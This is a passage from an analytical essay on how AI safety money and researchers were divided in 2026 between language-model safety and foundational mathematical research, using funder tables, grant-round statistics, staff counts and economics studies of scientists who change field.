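Open Philanthropy may instead have had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out its money fast enough, according to one person who had asked its staff at a conference. Someone else objected that it had publicly raised its standard for grants after the FTX collapse, as a funder does when money is limited. Open Philanthropy could have been short of both staff and money.

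The shortage affected some applicants more than others. A commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. Assessing a small grant can take nearly as much work as assessing a large one, so a well-known organisation might find it easier to get $1 million than an unknown individual would to get $10,000. Another participant thought the real division was between people the grantmakers knew and people they didn't.

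Manheim's premise was thus roughly right in July 2023 for established organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported, but wrong, or at least premature, for people who depended on small grants. None of this evidence distinguishes between the funding needs of language-model safety and foundational research. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for both, as well as for work on biotechnology, so its shortfall affected theorists as much as experimenters.

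### The money available in 2026

Safety funding has grown greatly since 2017, when one estimate put the whole field's spending for the year at about $9 million. In 2024, Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the institutions they work in). It committed $351 million in all of 2025 and $352 million in the single month of August 2026, and in September it expected its 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. Some of the largest grants cover two or three years, so grantees will spend the money more slowly than these commitments suggest.

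The organisation says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It still expects to refuse many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on those it considers most important.

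Manifund lists the following amounts for the largest funders as of 1 November 2026. Several are estimates or targets.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | the funder's own plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | estimate, from over $130 million in grants that it was finalising in June |
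| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | a target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | the funder's upper limit, which includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | a target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | the funder's forecast for its first round |
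| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | estimate |

With four smaller funders, the 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Some of this money is counted twice, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons. The totals also include AI governance and other work that isn't technical research. But even if every uncertain estimate were 50% too high, funding would have roughly doubled in a year.

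The table lists $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, but the organisation's own figure is $351 million. The higher figure is Manifund's sum of the public grant lists for two Coefficient Giving funds, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving counted its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding from any fund. The public lists also omit some large grants, and entries change as the organisation redates or reclassifies them. The second fund's total fell by $12 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Neither figure is wrong, but an estimate of growth needs both years from the same series.

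More money may be coming, though nobody knows how much. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) mentions a commitment to invest at least $1 billion, but safety is only one of its purposes. The People-First AI Fund, for example, gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations in its first wave of grants. By November the foundation had published no list of its safety-related grants, and Manifund found only three publicly named staff on the team responsible for them. If that team gives away $250 million in a year, that will be more than $80 million for each named staff member.

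The other expected source of funding is people who own shares in AI companies. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of Manifund, predicted that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI equity would soon be available for safety. But shareholders may sell later than expected or give to other causes. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but is unsure how large it will be or when it will come. It says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

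### What rejected applications show

Yet most applicants for this money don't get it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, an alignment research fund supported by other governments, charities and companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications to the fund's first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team ability, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. After expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals, 60 won grants from a total of £27 million. The winners come from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, so a good deal of the demand is for foundational research.

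Fewer than 8% of all applicants succeeded, but 59% of the shortlisted ones did. The second figure is more useful to a donor, who wants to know how many good projects remain unfunded, how good they are and what they would cost. Similar information is available for two smaller rounds in 2026. In one, the website grantmaking.ai awarded $1 million for reducing the risks of AI. The other was run by the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Max Harms, the fund's only manager, describes the results in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* and his ratings of the applicants in *How I’m Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*.

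| Round | Applications | Judged good | Funded | Rough cost of the good projects left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 101 shortlisted | 60 | at most £18 million |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 91 endorsed by reviewers | 33 | $1.8 million |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | over 100 | about 25 promising or very promising | 8 | $0.5 million |

The last column is the number of unfunded good projects multiplied by the average grant, or by the average request for the Corrigibility Research Fund. This calculation assumes that all the winners were among the applicants judged good. The Alignment Project's figure is an upper limit because reviewers presumably turned down some of the 41 unsuccessful finalists because their projects weren't good enough.

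Although these sums are large for the funds concerned, they are small for the field. Harms awarded $132,000 and could have spent an additional sum nearly four times as large on applicants he rated promising. Funding all the leftover projects in the table would cost about $27 million, less than a twelfth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. Extra money paid for extra projects in the Alignment Project, which began with a little over £15 million and later attracted another £12 million. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the increase, says its grant raised the number of already vetted, high-quality projects that the round could support. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects.

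A low acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a field is short of money, because the rate also falls when more weak applications come in. Harms considered about 75% of his applicants not promising. He complained about applications that an AI system had obviously written, and suspected that some people had simply told their software to find money. His applicants requested about $2.5 million in total, five times the cost of the promising applications he had to leave out. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers screened out 143 of the 581 applications.

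Rich funders have low acceptance rates too. The FTX Future Fund apparently accepted only about 4% of applications while trying to spend at least $100 million in a year. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% in one round of 2021 and 54% in another. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications asking for around $100 million from a grants programme funded by a $10 million donation from Elon Musk.

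Adding up rejections from different rounds would also count some people several times. Harms advised many of his unsuccessful applicants to try Lightcone Commons, which also imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Someone rejected in August can therefore receive a grant in October.

Even the number of good projects depends on who is judging. Harms asked an AI model for a second opinion on 93 applications and changed his mind about whether an applicant was promising in roughly 13% of cases, more often against the applicant. A grantmaker may also reject a good idea for lack of time. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from a general grants programme that funded 42 of 654 applications, says the programme turned down many great ideas, sometimes because it lacked the money and sometimes because it couldn't assess the proposal in enough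 depth or had a conflict of interest.

Rejected applications also don't include the projects that nobody proposes. Harms named philosophical work and mathematical formalisation among the most obvious promising approaches to corrigibility, and said almost no one had applied to do them. Many applicants wanted to test whether current language models would resist correction, which he thought easy and not very interesting. One of his eight grants, for $20,000, did go to an attempt at formalisation. A larger budget would therefore mostly have paid for more experiments on language models. But a single small fund run by someone with strong views is weak evidence about the whole field. The Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million and had the backing of a government institute, attracted plenty of mathematicians. Some theorists might apply for larger or longer grants but not to a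 new fund with a suggested ceiling of $35,000.

### Large organisations, small teams and individuals

For large, established organisations, Manheim's fourth premise is much easier to defend now than when he wrote it. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million date from 2026, and its staff encourage strong grantees to ask for more. Large organisations like these mainly lack researchers, managers, time to grow and, for some experiments, access to company models. An organisation that Coefficient Giving declines to fund may be badly short of money, even while similar organisations have more than they can spend quickly. This is because several of the other large funders look for grantees themselves and ignore or refuse most unsolicited proposals.

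Small teams have more sources of money than in 2023, and the amounts have repeatedly exceeded expectations. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million and then recommended $63 million. The first round of Lightcone Commons grew from a planned $15–25 million to about $45 million. But the Alignment Project, which suited academic teams, is not expected to return soon. UK AISI had announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme unlikely that year. Other academic grants should follow. A few tens of millions of dollars would probably still buy good work from small teams, including theorists. To use much more than that, funders would need new founders and mentors.

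Individuals have lost one source of grants and gained another. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has become a large source of small grants, with $9.15 million across 1,276 grants by November 2026. Most of these averaged about $3,000, but 95 averaged nearly $60,000 and went to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A newcomer can therefore get money quickly, but an independent researcher who needs a second or third year's salary has fewer obvious places to apply. An extra $50,000 could still determine whether that researcher's work happens.

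Donors have difficulty finding that researcher. To give away $132,000, Harms read more than 100 applications, spent about 13 hours checking his ratings against the AI model's, and interviewed some of the finalists by video. A grantmaker at a large foundation could spend the same time on a single grant a hundred times that size, so individual researchers can stay short of money while the field has plenty.

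## How money and people are divided today

Lists of staff, papers and grants show roughly how AI safety divides its resources between language-model safety and foundational research, but each list omits a different part of the field. The main lists also classify theory-led empirical research as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, together with much work that has no mathematical theory behind it.

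Timaeus and Simplex are the clearest examples of organisations doing theory-led work. Timaeus applies singular learning theory to how networks change during training. Simplex looks for a simple geometry in how well-trained models represent what they have learned. Such experiments count as foundational research only under a broad definition of the term.

### Staff at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations in technical safety research, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. It estimates that there were about 300 in 2022. It puts each organisation in one category. Agent foundations has eight people: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed separately under theoretical research, has four. Foundational research therefore has 12 people under the narrow definition, or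 2% of the total. The broad definition adds eight people at Timaeus and two at Simplex, which brings the number to 22, or just under 4%.

The analysis has a category called "LLM safety", with 82 people, but most groups in several other categories also study existing language models. A fairer count would include:

- 112 people in interpretability, leaving out Timaeus and Simplex
- 100 at organisations that evaluate what models can and will do
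- 11 in AI control, which tries to get useful work from a model even if it is trying to undermine its supervisors
- 4 who monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour

That brings the total for language-model safety to 309 people, or about 26 for each foundational researcher under the narrow definition and 14 under the broad one. Another 190 people are in a miscellaneous category that is mostly empirical, so the real ratios are probably higher.

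The count misses some theorists because it gives each organisation a single category. All 50 people at UK AISI count as evaluators, although a few of them try to prove that methods of overseeing AI systems would work. Theorists without an employer are also mostly missing. The category lost 10 of its 18 positions when MIRI's team left, and Garrabrant and Demski have no entries of their own. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on how minds form concepts, have none either. Correcting a few omissions like these could double the narrow count, but only to about 4% of the field.

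The largest omissions are probably inside AI companies. The analysis estimates that Anthropic has 40 safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. These figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. They cover only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, though many other employees may work on safety some of the time. Another reader noted that the estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 edition, and suggested that the current total might therefore be 50% to 100% too low. The reply was that part of the rise came from a simpler method, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size.

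### Staff on each research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by research agenda, so it can separate people who share an employer. Its theory section has nine agendas. Agent foundations has no staffing estimate, but the entry names eight researchers. The estimates for the other eight agendas are small:

- **Learning-theoretic agenda, 3 people.** Vanessa Kosoy and her colleagues want a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned.
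- **Asymptotic guarantees, 5 to 10.** This is the work on proofs about oversight, mostly at UK AISI.
- **Heuristic explanations, 1 to 10.** ARC wants to predict how a network will behave by reasoning about its structure, at least as accurately as by running it on many sample inputs. Such a method might find dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in the samples.
- **Tiling agents, 1 to 10.** The problem is how an AI system could modify itself without losing its original goals.
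- **Natural abstractions, 1 to 10.** This is a theory of how concepts are learned and when one system's concepts can be translated into another's.
- **Behaviour alignment theory, 1 to 10.** Researchers try to prove when powerful agents would seek power or resist correction, then test the results where they can.
- **Other work on corrigibility, 1 to 10.** It looks for obstacles to building systems that let people correct them.
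- **High-actuation spaces, 1 to 10.** Its supporters want to describe an AI system's goals in a way that would still apply if future systems ran on very different hardware.

The estimates add up to between 14 and 73 people. Even the lower total may include someone twice, since a person can appear under several agendas. Demski, for example, is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Wentworth under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory.

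The definition of foundational research matters more here than in the count by organisation. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people study how structures develop during training, and another 10 to 50 study the geometry of models' representations. Adding both groups raises the range to 34 to 173. But these groups include people who only observe what models learn, without a mathematical theory to test, so the top of this range is too high.

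Language-model safety is much larger than foundational research under either definition. Between 10 and 50 people work on emergent misalignment alone, although that agenda was new in 2025. More than 500 work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model until its outputs are acceptable. That is about seven times the top of the range for foundational research under the narrow definition.

Most of those 500 people work in the post-training teams of AI companies, which turn a raw text predictor into a product that follows instructions. Whether they are safety researchers is debatable. Arb Research says the case for iterative alignment depends on several optimistic assumptions, including that models will not start deceiving their trainers without warning and that training for good behaviour also teaches a model to avoid bad behaviour. Someone who rejects those assumptions could say the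 teams are mainly improving a product. Arb also puts safety teams at under 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. In a company of 4,000 people, each percentage point is 40 people, so a slightly different definition of safety work could add or remove more people than agent foundations employs in total.

These figures are rough. Arb Research's staff are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each. Their *Methodology* page also says that they mostly capture work already clear enough to write a paper about. They probably miss more foundational research than language-model safety work, since a theorist may spend a long time trying to define a problem before having anything to publish.

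### Published papers

The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to the summer of 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpretability (657), training models to behave as intended (457), robustness to inputs designed to cause failures (298), or deliberate attempts to make models misbehave (286). Only 27, about 1.2%, are about agent foundations. That is a minimum for foundational research, because some of the 164 papers on scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) prove theorems, while others test oversight on language models. The classification doesn't separate these two groups or show how many of the interpretability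 papers are theory-led.

Theoretical work makes up a larger share of a count that includes less formal publications. Arb Research gathered about 800 links to papers and blog posts from a single year and listed 65 of them, or about 8%, under its nine theory agendas. Adding the agendas on development during training and the geometry of representations brings the total to 92, or nearly 12%. The conference count leaves out blog posts and preprints, where many foundational researchers publish their work.

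A subject with few conference papers isn't necessarily short of money or people. AI control has 9 conference papers, a third as many as agent foundations, but Arb Research lists 22 publications on it from one year and estimates that 5 to 50 people work on it.

The conference data show that much safety research takes place outside the organisations in the headcount. Of the 954 conference papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had an identifiable connection to a known safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed about a tenth of such connections, too few to change this conclusion. Most of the other papers presumably came from university and company researchers who do not work for a safety group. Since so few conference papers are about agent foundations, counting these researchers would probably make the division more unequal.

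### Resolution and the change in 2026

Large grants for foundational research were rare until recently. In 2025 Coefficient Giving offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of the areas required experiments on language models, but some theoretical work was also eligible, such as mathematical study of which solutions a network's training tends to favour.

Arb Research names funders for only two of the nine theory agendas it lists. UK AISI funds the work on asymptotic guarantees. The learning-theoretic agenda has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, UK AISI and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. The other seven may also have funding, since Arb Research doesn't collect funding totals. Its entry on AI control names no funder either, although Redwood Research, which specialises in control, has since received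 more than $70 million over two years.

In 2026 Resolution, the organisation that Garrabrant and Demski joined, received a grant of $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional. The full grant is four times what Coefficient Giving's 2025 call offered for all 21 areas. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people, which could be several times the combined staff of all the agent foundations and theory groups in the 2025 headcount. Smaller funds also support foundational work, including one run by Iliad, an organisation for mathematical research on alignment.

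The $160 million grant is more than twice as large as Redwood's, but it doesn't make foundational research better funded than language-model safety. It is about 9% of the $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026, though its share of technical funding alone would be larger. Resolution is also unlikely to spend it all in one year. Divided among 80 people, it comes to $2 million each, so it must last several years or pay for much besides salaries.

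### Whether foundational research is still neglected

The table compares the two definitions. The rows that include Resolution assume that it fills every planned position with someone not already counted, that all these hires do foundational research, and that the rest of the field stays the same size.

| Measure | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at safety organisations in 2025, out of 604 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | 12 (2%) | 22 (4%) |
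| Staff estimates added across agendas (Arb Research) | 14–73 | 34–173 |
| Papers and posts from one year, out of about 800 (Arb Research) | 65 (8%) | 92 (12%) |
| Conference papers since 2019, out of 2,328 | 27 (1%), plus some of the 164 on oversight | the same, plus some of the 657 on interpretability |
| Staff at safety organisations with Resolution at 40–80 people | 52–92 (8–13%) | 62–102 (10–15%) |
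| Language-model safety staff per foundational researcher in 2025 | 26 | 14 |
| The same ratio with Resolution at 40–80 people | 3–6 | 3–5 |

Including theory-led work nearly doubles the 2025 headcount for foundational research, but it remains a very small part of the field. Hiring at Resolution makes a much larger difference. Once Resolution has hired 40 people, including theory-led work changes foundational research's share by only about two percentage points.

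Whether a field is neglected depends on the value of its work as well as the size of its share. If returns are logarithmic and language-model safety would be N times as valuable as foundational research at equal size, the next researcher does equal good in either field when language-model safety has N times the staff. In 2025 it had 26 times the staff under the narrow definition and 14 times under the broad one. Someone who thought language-model safety was five times as valuable at equal size would therefore have sent the next researcher to foundational work under either definition. With Resolution fully staffed, the ratio falls to between 3 and 6, and the same person would be close to indifferent.

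The result changes again if the 500 or more people who work on iterative alignment count as language-model safety researchers. Even with Resolution fully staffed, the ratio would then rise to 9 to 16 under the narrow definition and 8 to 13 under the broad one. Someone who values language-model safety five times as highly would still prefer foundational research. So after 2026, whether foundational research looks neglected depends more on how company post-training teams are classified than on how theory-led experiments are.

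All these ratios rely on plans and on a count from 2025. Resolution may hire slowly, or it may hire people from Dovetail, ARC and other groups already in the count, which would add fewer researchers to the field than it employs. Language-model safety is also growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety staff grow 21% a year, and at that rate the 309 people would become about 374 in a year. The break-even point with Resolution fully staffed would then be between 4 and 7 under the narrow definition.

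The totals also don't show which kinds of foundational research are short of people or money. A large agent foundations team at Resolution would do little for ARC's work on heuristic explanations, which has at most about ten researchers, or for an independent theorist who doesn't want to join a large organisation. Four funders have supported Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, but it still has only about three full-time researchers, which suggests that suitable mathematicians may be harder to find than the money to pay them.

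## Whether skills transfer between mathematics and experiment

Manheim's fifth premise, that the people likely to contribute to mathematical safety are not all equally suited to machine learning, is almost certainly true as worded. But a funder deciding whether to pay a particular mathematician to do theory also needs to know how much worse that person would be at experiments, how much good each kind of work does, and whether the person would agree to switch.

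### What a mathematician gives up by switching

Let one unit of theory be what an average foundational researcher achieves in a year, and one unit of experiment what an average researcher in language-model safety does. Suppose a mathematician could produce either 1 unit of theory or 0.3 units of experiment in a year. The mathematician would give up 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, units of theory for each unit of experiment, so they should switch to experiment only if a unit of it does more than about 3.3 times as much good as a unit of theory.

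Suppose a mathematician could produce only 0.3 units of experiment in the time it takes to produce one unit of theory. If a unit of experiment does five times as much good as a unit of theory, those 0.3 units are worth 1.5 units of theory, and the mathematician should switch. Someone equally good at both should stay in theory if a unit of theory does even slightly more good. Deciding whether mathematicians should switch therefore requires an estimate of the marginal value of each kind of work, as well as a comparison of their skills.

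The 2025 staffing ratios allow a rough estimate. Suppose, as before, that returns are logarithmic and that language-model safety would be five times as valuable as foundational research if the two fields were the same size. The next unit of work on language-model safety is then worth 5/r times as much as the next unit of foundational research, where r is the number of language-model safety staff per foundational researcher.

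| Language-model safety staff per foundational researcher | Value of a unit of experiment, in units of theory | How many times as valuable language-model safety must be at equal size before the mathematician should switch |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (2025, narrow definition) | 0.19 | 87 |
| 14 (2025, broad definition) | 0.36 | 47 |
| 6 (Resolution with 40 staff, narrow definition) | 0.83 | 20 |
| 3 (Resolution with 80 staff, broad definition) | 1.7 | 10 |

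Manheim's premise makes a difference only in the last row. In the first three, a unit of theory does more good than a unit of experiment, so even a mathematician equally good at both should stay in theory. In the last row, a mathematician equally good at both should switch to experiment, but the one who produces 0.3 units of experiment should not. If total good grew with the square root of a field's size, the four values would be about 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.9, and unequal skill would be the reason to stay in theory in most cases. Someone who sees little value in theory, whatever the size of the field, could reject all of these figures.

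Economists distinguish absolute advantage, which means being better at something, from comparative advantage, which means giving up less other work to do it. Suppose an engineer can produce 1.2 units of either theory or experiment. The engineer has an absolute advantage over the mathematician in both, but gives up 1 unit of theory for each unit of experiment, while the mathematician gives up 3.3. The mathematician therefore has a comparative advantage in theory despite being worse at it.

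Suppose a mathematician can produce 1 unit of theory or 0.3 units of experiment, an engineer can produce 1.2 units of either, and a unit of experiment does twice as much good as a unit of theory. Putting the mathematician on theory and the engineer on experiments yields 1 + 2 × 1.2, or 3.4. Swapping them yields 1.2 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.8. An employer who hired the best available theorist for the theory job would choose the engineer, gaining 0.2 from theory but losing 1.8 from experiments.

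Retraining raises the threshold. If the mathematician has five years left to work and spends the first learning to run experiments, a unit of experiment must do about 4.2 times as much good as a unit of theory. With two years left, the threshold is 6.7. But practice may improve the mathematician's experiments. Someone who produced 0.1 units of experiment in the first year and 0.6 in each of the next four would have a threshold of 2. A funder who judged mathematicians by their first attempt at machine learning would underestimate those who improve with practice.

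### Ability and willingness

A mathematician may be able to do another job well and still not want it. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street while he was a graduate student, and also worked part time for another investment firm. He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues, but went back to mathematics because he preferred longer and freer projects.

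How much willingness matters to a funder depends on what is scarce. Suppose a funder offers jobs to 100 mathematicians like the one in the example. Twenty would accept a job in theory, but only five would accept one running experiments. The funder can get 20 units of theory or 1.5 units of experimental work, so offering the experimental jobs is better only if a unit of experimental work does more than 13 times as much good as a unit of theory.

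But offering theory jobs also costs four times as much in salaries. A funder short of money should compare the value of the work per salary, which brings the threshold back to 3.3, while a funder with more money than suitable people should use a figure closer to 13. Large funders have moved towards the second situation since 2023, which strengthens the case for offering mathematicians the work they want to do.

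### What happens when scientists change subject

Economists have studied how much it takes to redirect scientists and how those scientists fare afterwards, though not in AI safety. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, describes his research on competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

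Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. For each competition, he knew how much money was available, how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the topic, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists ignore large sums for unfamiliar topics but compete for similar sums in areas close to their earlier work, they must find it hard to change. He estimated that a scientist would want roughly $4 million in expected funds to make a 30% change, which is more than any of the agency's common grants provides. Changes of that size were common in his data. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that a change of one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

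These prices don't carry over directly to mathematicians. The $4 million is research funding, which a biomedical scientist may need to re-equip a laboratory, while a mathematician may need little more than a salary. The estimate also reflects both willingness and ability, since a scientist may avoid a distant topic because they dislike it or because they are unlikely to do it well. Finally, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

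Scientists who change subject, even willingly, may do less influential work in the new one. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) measured how far new work departed from a researcher's earlier work and found that impact declined as the distance grew, which they called the "pivot penalty". An anonymous reviewer praised the data in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), but thought the study had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer also suggested that the decline might partly reflect the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

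The larger difficulty for a safety funder is that scientific impact differs from safety value. A number theorist's first paper on AI oversight might have less scientific impact than another paper on number theory and still do far more for safety. The penalty is evidence that newcomers start at a disadvantage, but it is weaker evidence that they shouldn't change fields.

Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, studied American mathematicians after an influx from the former Soviet Union. Over 1,000 mathematicians left the region after 1992, and about a third settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely in isolation and concentrated on certain fields, such as differential equations, so the newcomers brought much more competition to some Americans than to others. Borjas and Doran used records of more than 700,000 papers to follow Americans who had started their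 careers inside or outside the ten largest Soviet fields.

Many of the Americans who had started in the ten fields moved away from them. The chance that one of their later papers was outside those fields rose from 30–35% in the 1980s to about 50% by 2005. The chance that the other Americans would write a paper inside the ten fields stayed at roughly 20%. The move away was stronger in the United States than in the rest of the world, where the influx was proportionally smaller.

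Borjas and Doran explain these moves with a rule much like the one in the mathematician example. A mathematician compares the value of working in the present field with the value of working in another, minus the effort of moving, which includes learning new techniques and finding new collaborators. Since the mathematician originally chose the more rewarding field, leaving makes sense only if competition reduces that field's value by more than the effort of moving.

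Borjas and Doran measured part of the difficulty of switching fields as time between papers. Before 1992, mathematicians who stayed inside the ten Soviet fields, or outside them, published again after 0.8 to 1 year on average. A first paper on the other side took 2.2 to 2.3 years, which is 1.2 to 1.5 years longer. The average for all crossings, including those by people who had already worked on both sides, was only 1.1 to 1.2 years, so most of the delay seems to come with the first crossing. After 1992, however, Americans leaving the Soviet fields for the first time took an average of 5.1 years. Borjas and Doran think this was partly because many people were trying to make the same kind of move at once.

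A move from mathematics to experiments could take longer than these figures suggest. The mathematicians in the study went on doing mathematics, whereas a new experimenter in AI safety must also learn to train models, run code and judge noisy results. The averages also cover only people who eventually published in their new field, not those who tried and gave up. But moves within mathematics aren't trivial either, since the typical pair of fields is 0.99 apart on the study's citation-based measure of distance, which runs from 0 (the same field) to 1 (the most distant).

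The influx made an average American in the Soviet fields much more likely to leave, but had almost no such effect on the most prolific 1% or so. These mathematicians could change fields more easily than their colleagues, since switching after 1992 delayed their next paper by less. Borjas and Doran conclude that they probably also gained the most from the émigrés' ideas, which gave them better reasons to stay. A funder hoping to attract leading mathematicians to AI safety may likewise find that they can switch more easily than others but have more reason not to.

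Winning a major prize can change a researcher's reasons for staying in one subject. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran compared Fields medallists with similarly brilliant mathematicians who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, but afterwards the winners explored more unfamiliar topics and wrote fewer papers. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper attributes about half of the decline to this exploration. The medal removed one reason for sticking to the old subject, though it presumably didn't make anyone better at learning a new one.

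Job security alone doesn't seem to be enough to get researchers to enter new fields. In *Cognitive Mobility*, experienced mathematicians who probably had tenure were less likely than their juniors to respond to the Soviet influx by entering a new field for the first time.

### Mathematicians who have moved into AI safety

Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment, and became head of research at Timaeus. He is now a founder of Resolution, which describes the work at Timaeus as one of the few alignment agendas to connect pure theory with practical applications in models with billions of parameters. That description is weak evidence because Resolution is praising its own founder's work, but Murfet did move into alignment while remaining a mathematician.

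In theory-led empirical research, a mathematician can work out what a theory predicts while colleagues run the experiments, so the choice between 1 unit of theory and 0.3 units of experiment is too simple here. Resolution expects such combinations to be useful in other areas too. For example, singular learning theory might show when during training a model's behaviour is easiest to influence, and research on oversight might determine what that behaviour should be.

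Some mathematicians may be able to contribute without changing fields. Research on heuristic explanations, ARC's speciality, has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Resolution suggests that people or methods from other parts of complexity theory may be able to settle them. But outsiders can contribute at low cost only after someone who understands both subjects has turned a worry about AI into a precise conjecture, and choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, according to Resolution.

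Tsimerman's move was more surprising. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported soon after the award that he was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared this to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Ambrogioni is joking, but he is also making an argument about comparative advantage, which assumes that Tsimerman will stop doing what he does best.

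Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians can help explain how systems of AI agents behave and can prove that the systems won't act in unintended ways. His earlier career also depended on applying tools from one area of mathematics to another where nobody had used them. He and two colleagues used methods he had learned from a problem in number theory to prove a 1970s conjecture about geometric spaces.

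Tsimerman also sees less value in staying in ordinary mathematics than he once did. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they would prepare for may not exist. He has also written that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for solving problems and might not want to continue if machines did it better. If he is right, many more mathematicians may soon be willing to move into safety research. But the same progress would make their proofs less valuable to safety unless they could contribute something the machines lacked, such as judgement about which theorems matter.

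By September 2026, Tsimerman was also scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute and was on leave from Toronto, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. It hopes to find precise, reusable ways to measure AI risks. Coefficient Giving supplied the initial $10 million.

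Younger researchers can also enter the field through other routes, including two London programmes described in Iliad's *Announcing* (2026). The Intensive is a month-long course on subjects including learning theory, agent foundations, interpretability and oversight, scheduled for April, June and August. Iliad selects participants for their ability in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and pays for their travel and housing. The Fellowship offers three months of mentored research, and doing well in the Intensive can help someone get a place. Neither programme requires a doctorate. Iliad also runs a conference on mathematical alignment for more than 100 people, first held in 2024 (Iliad, 2026).

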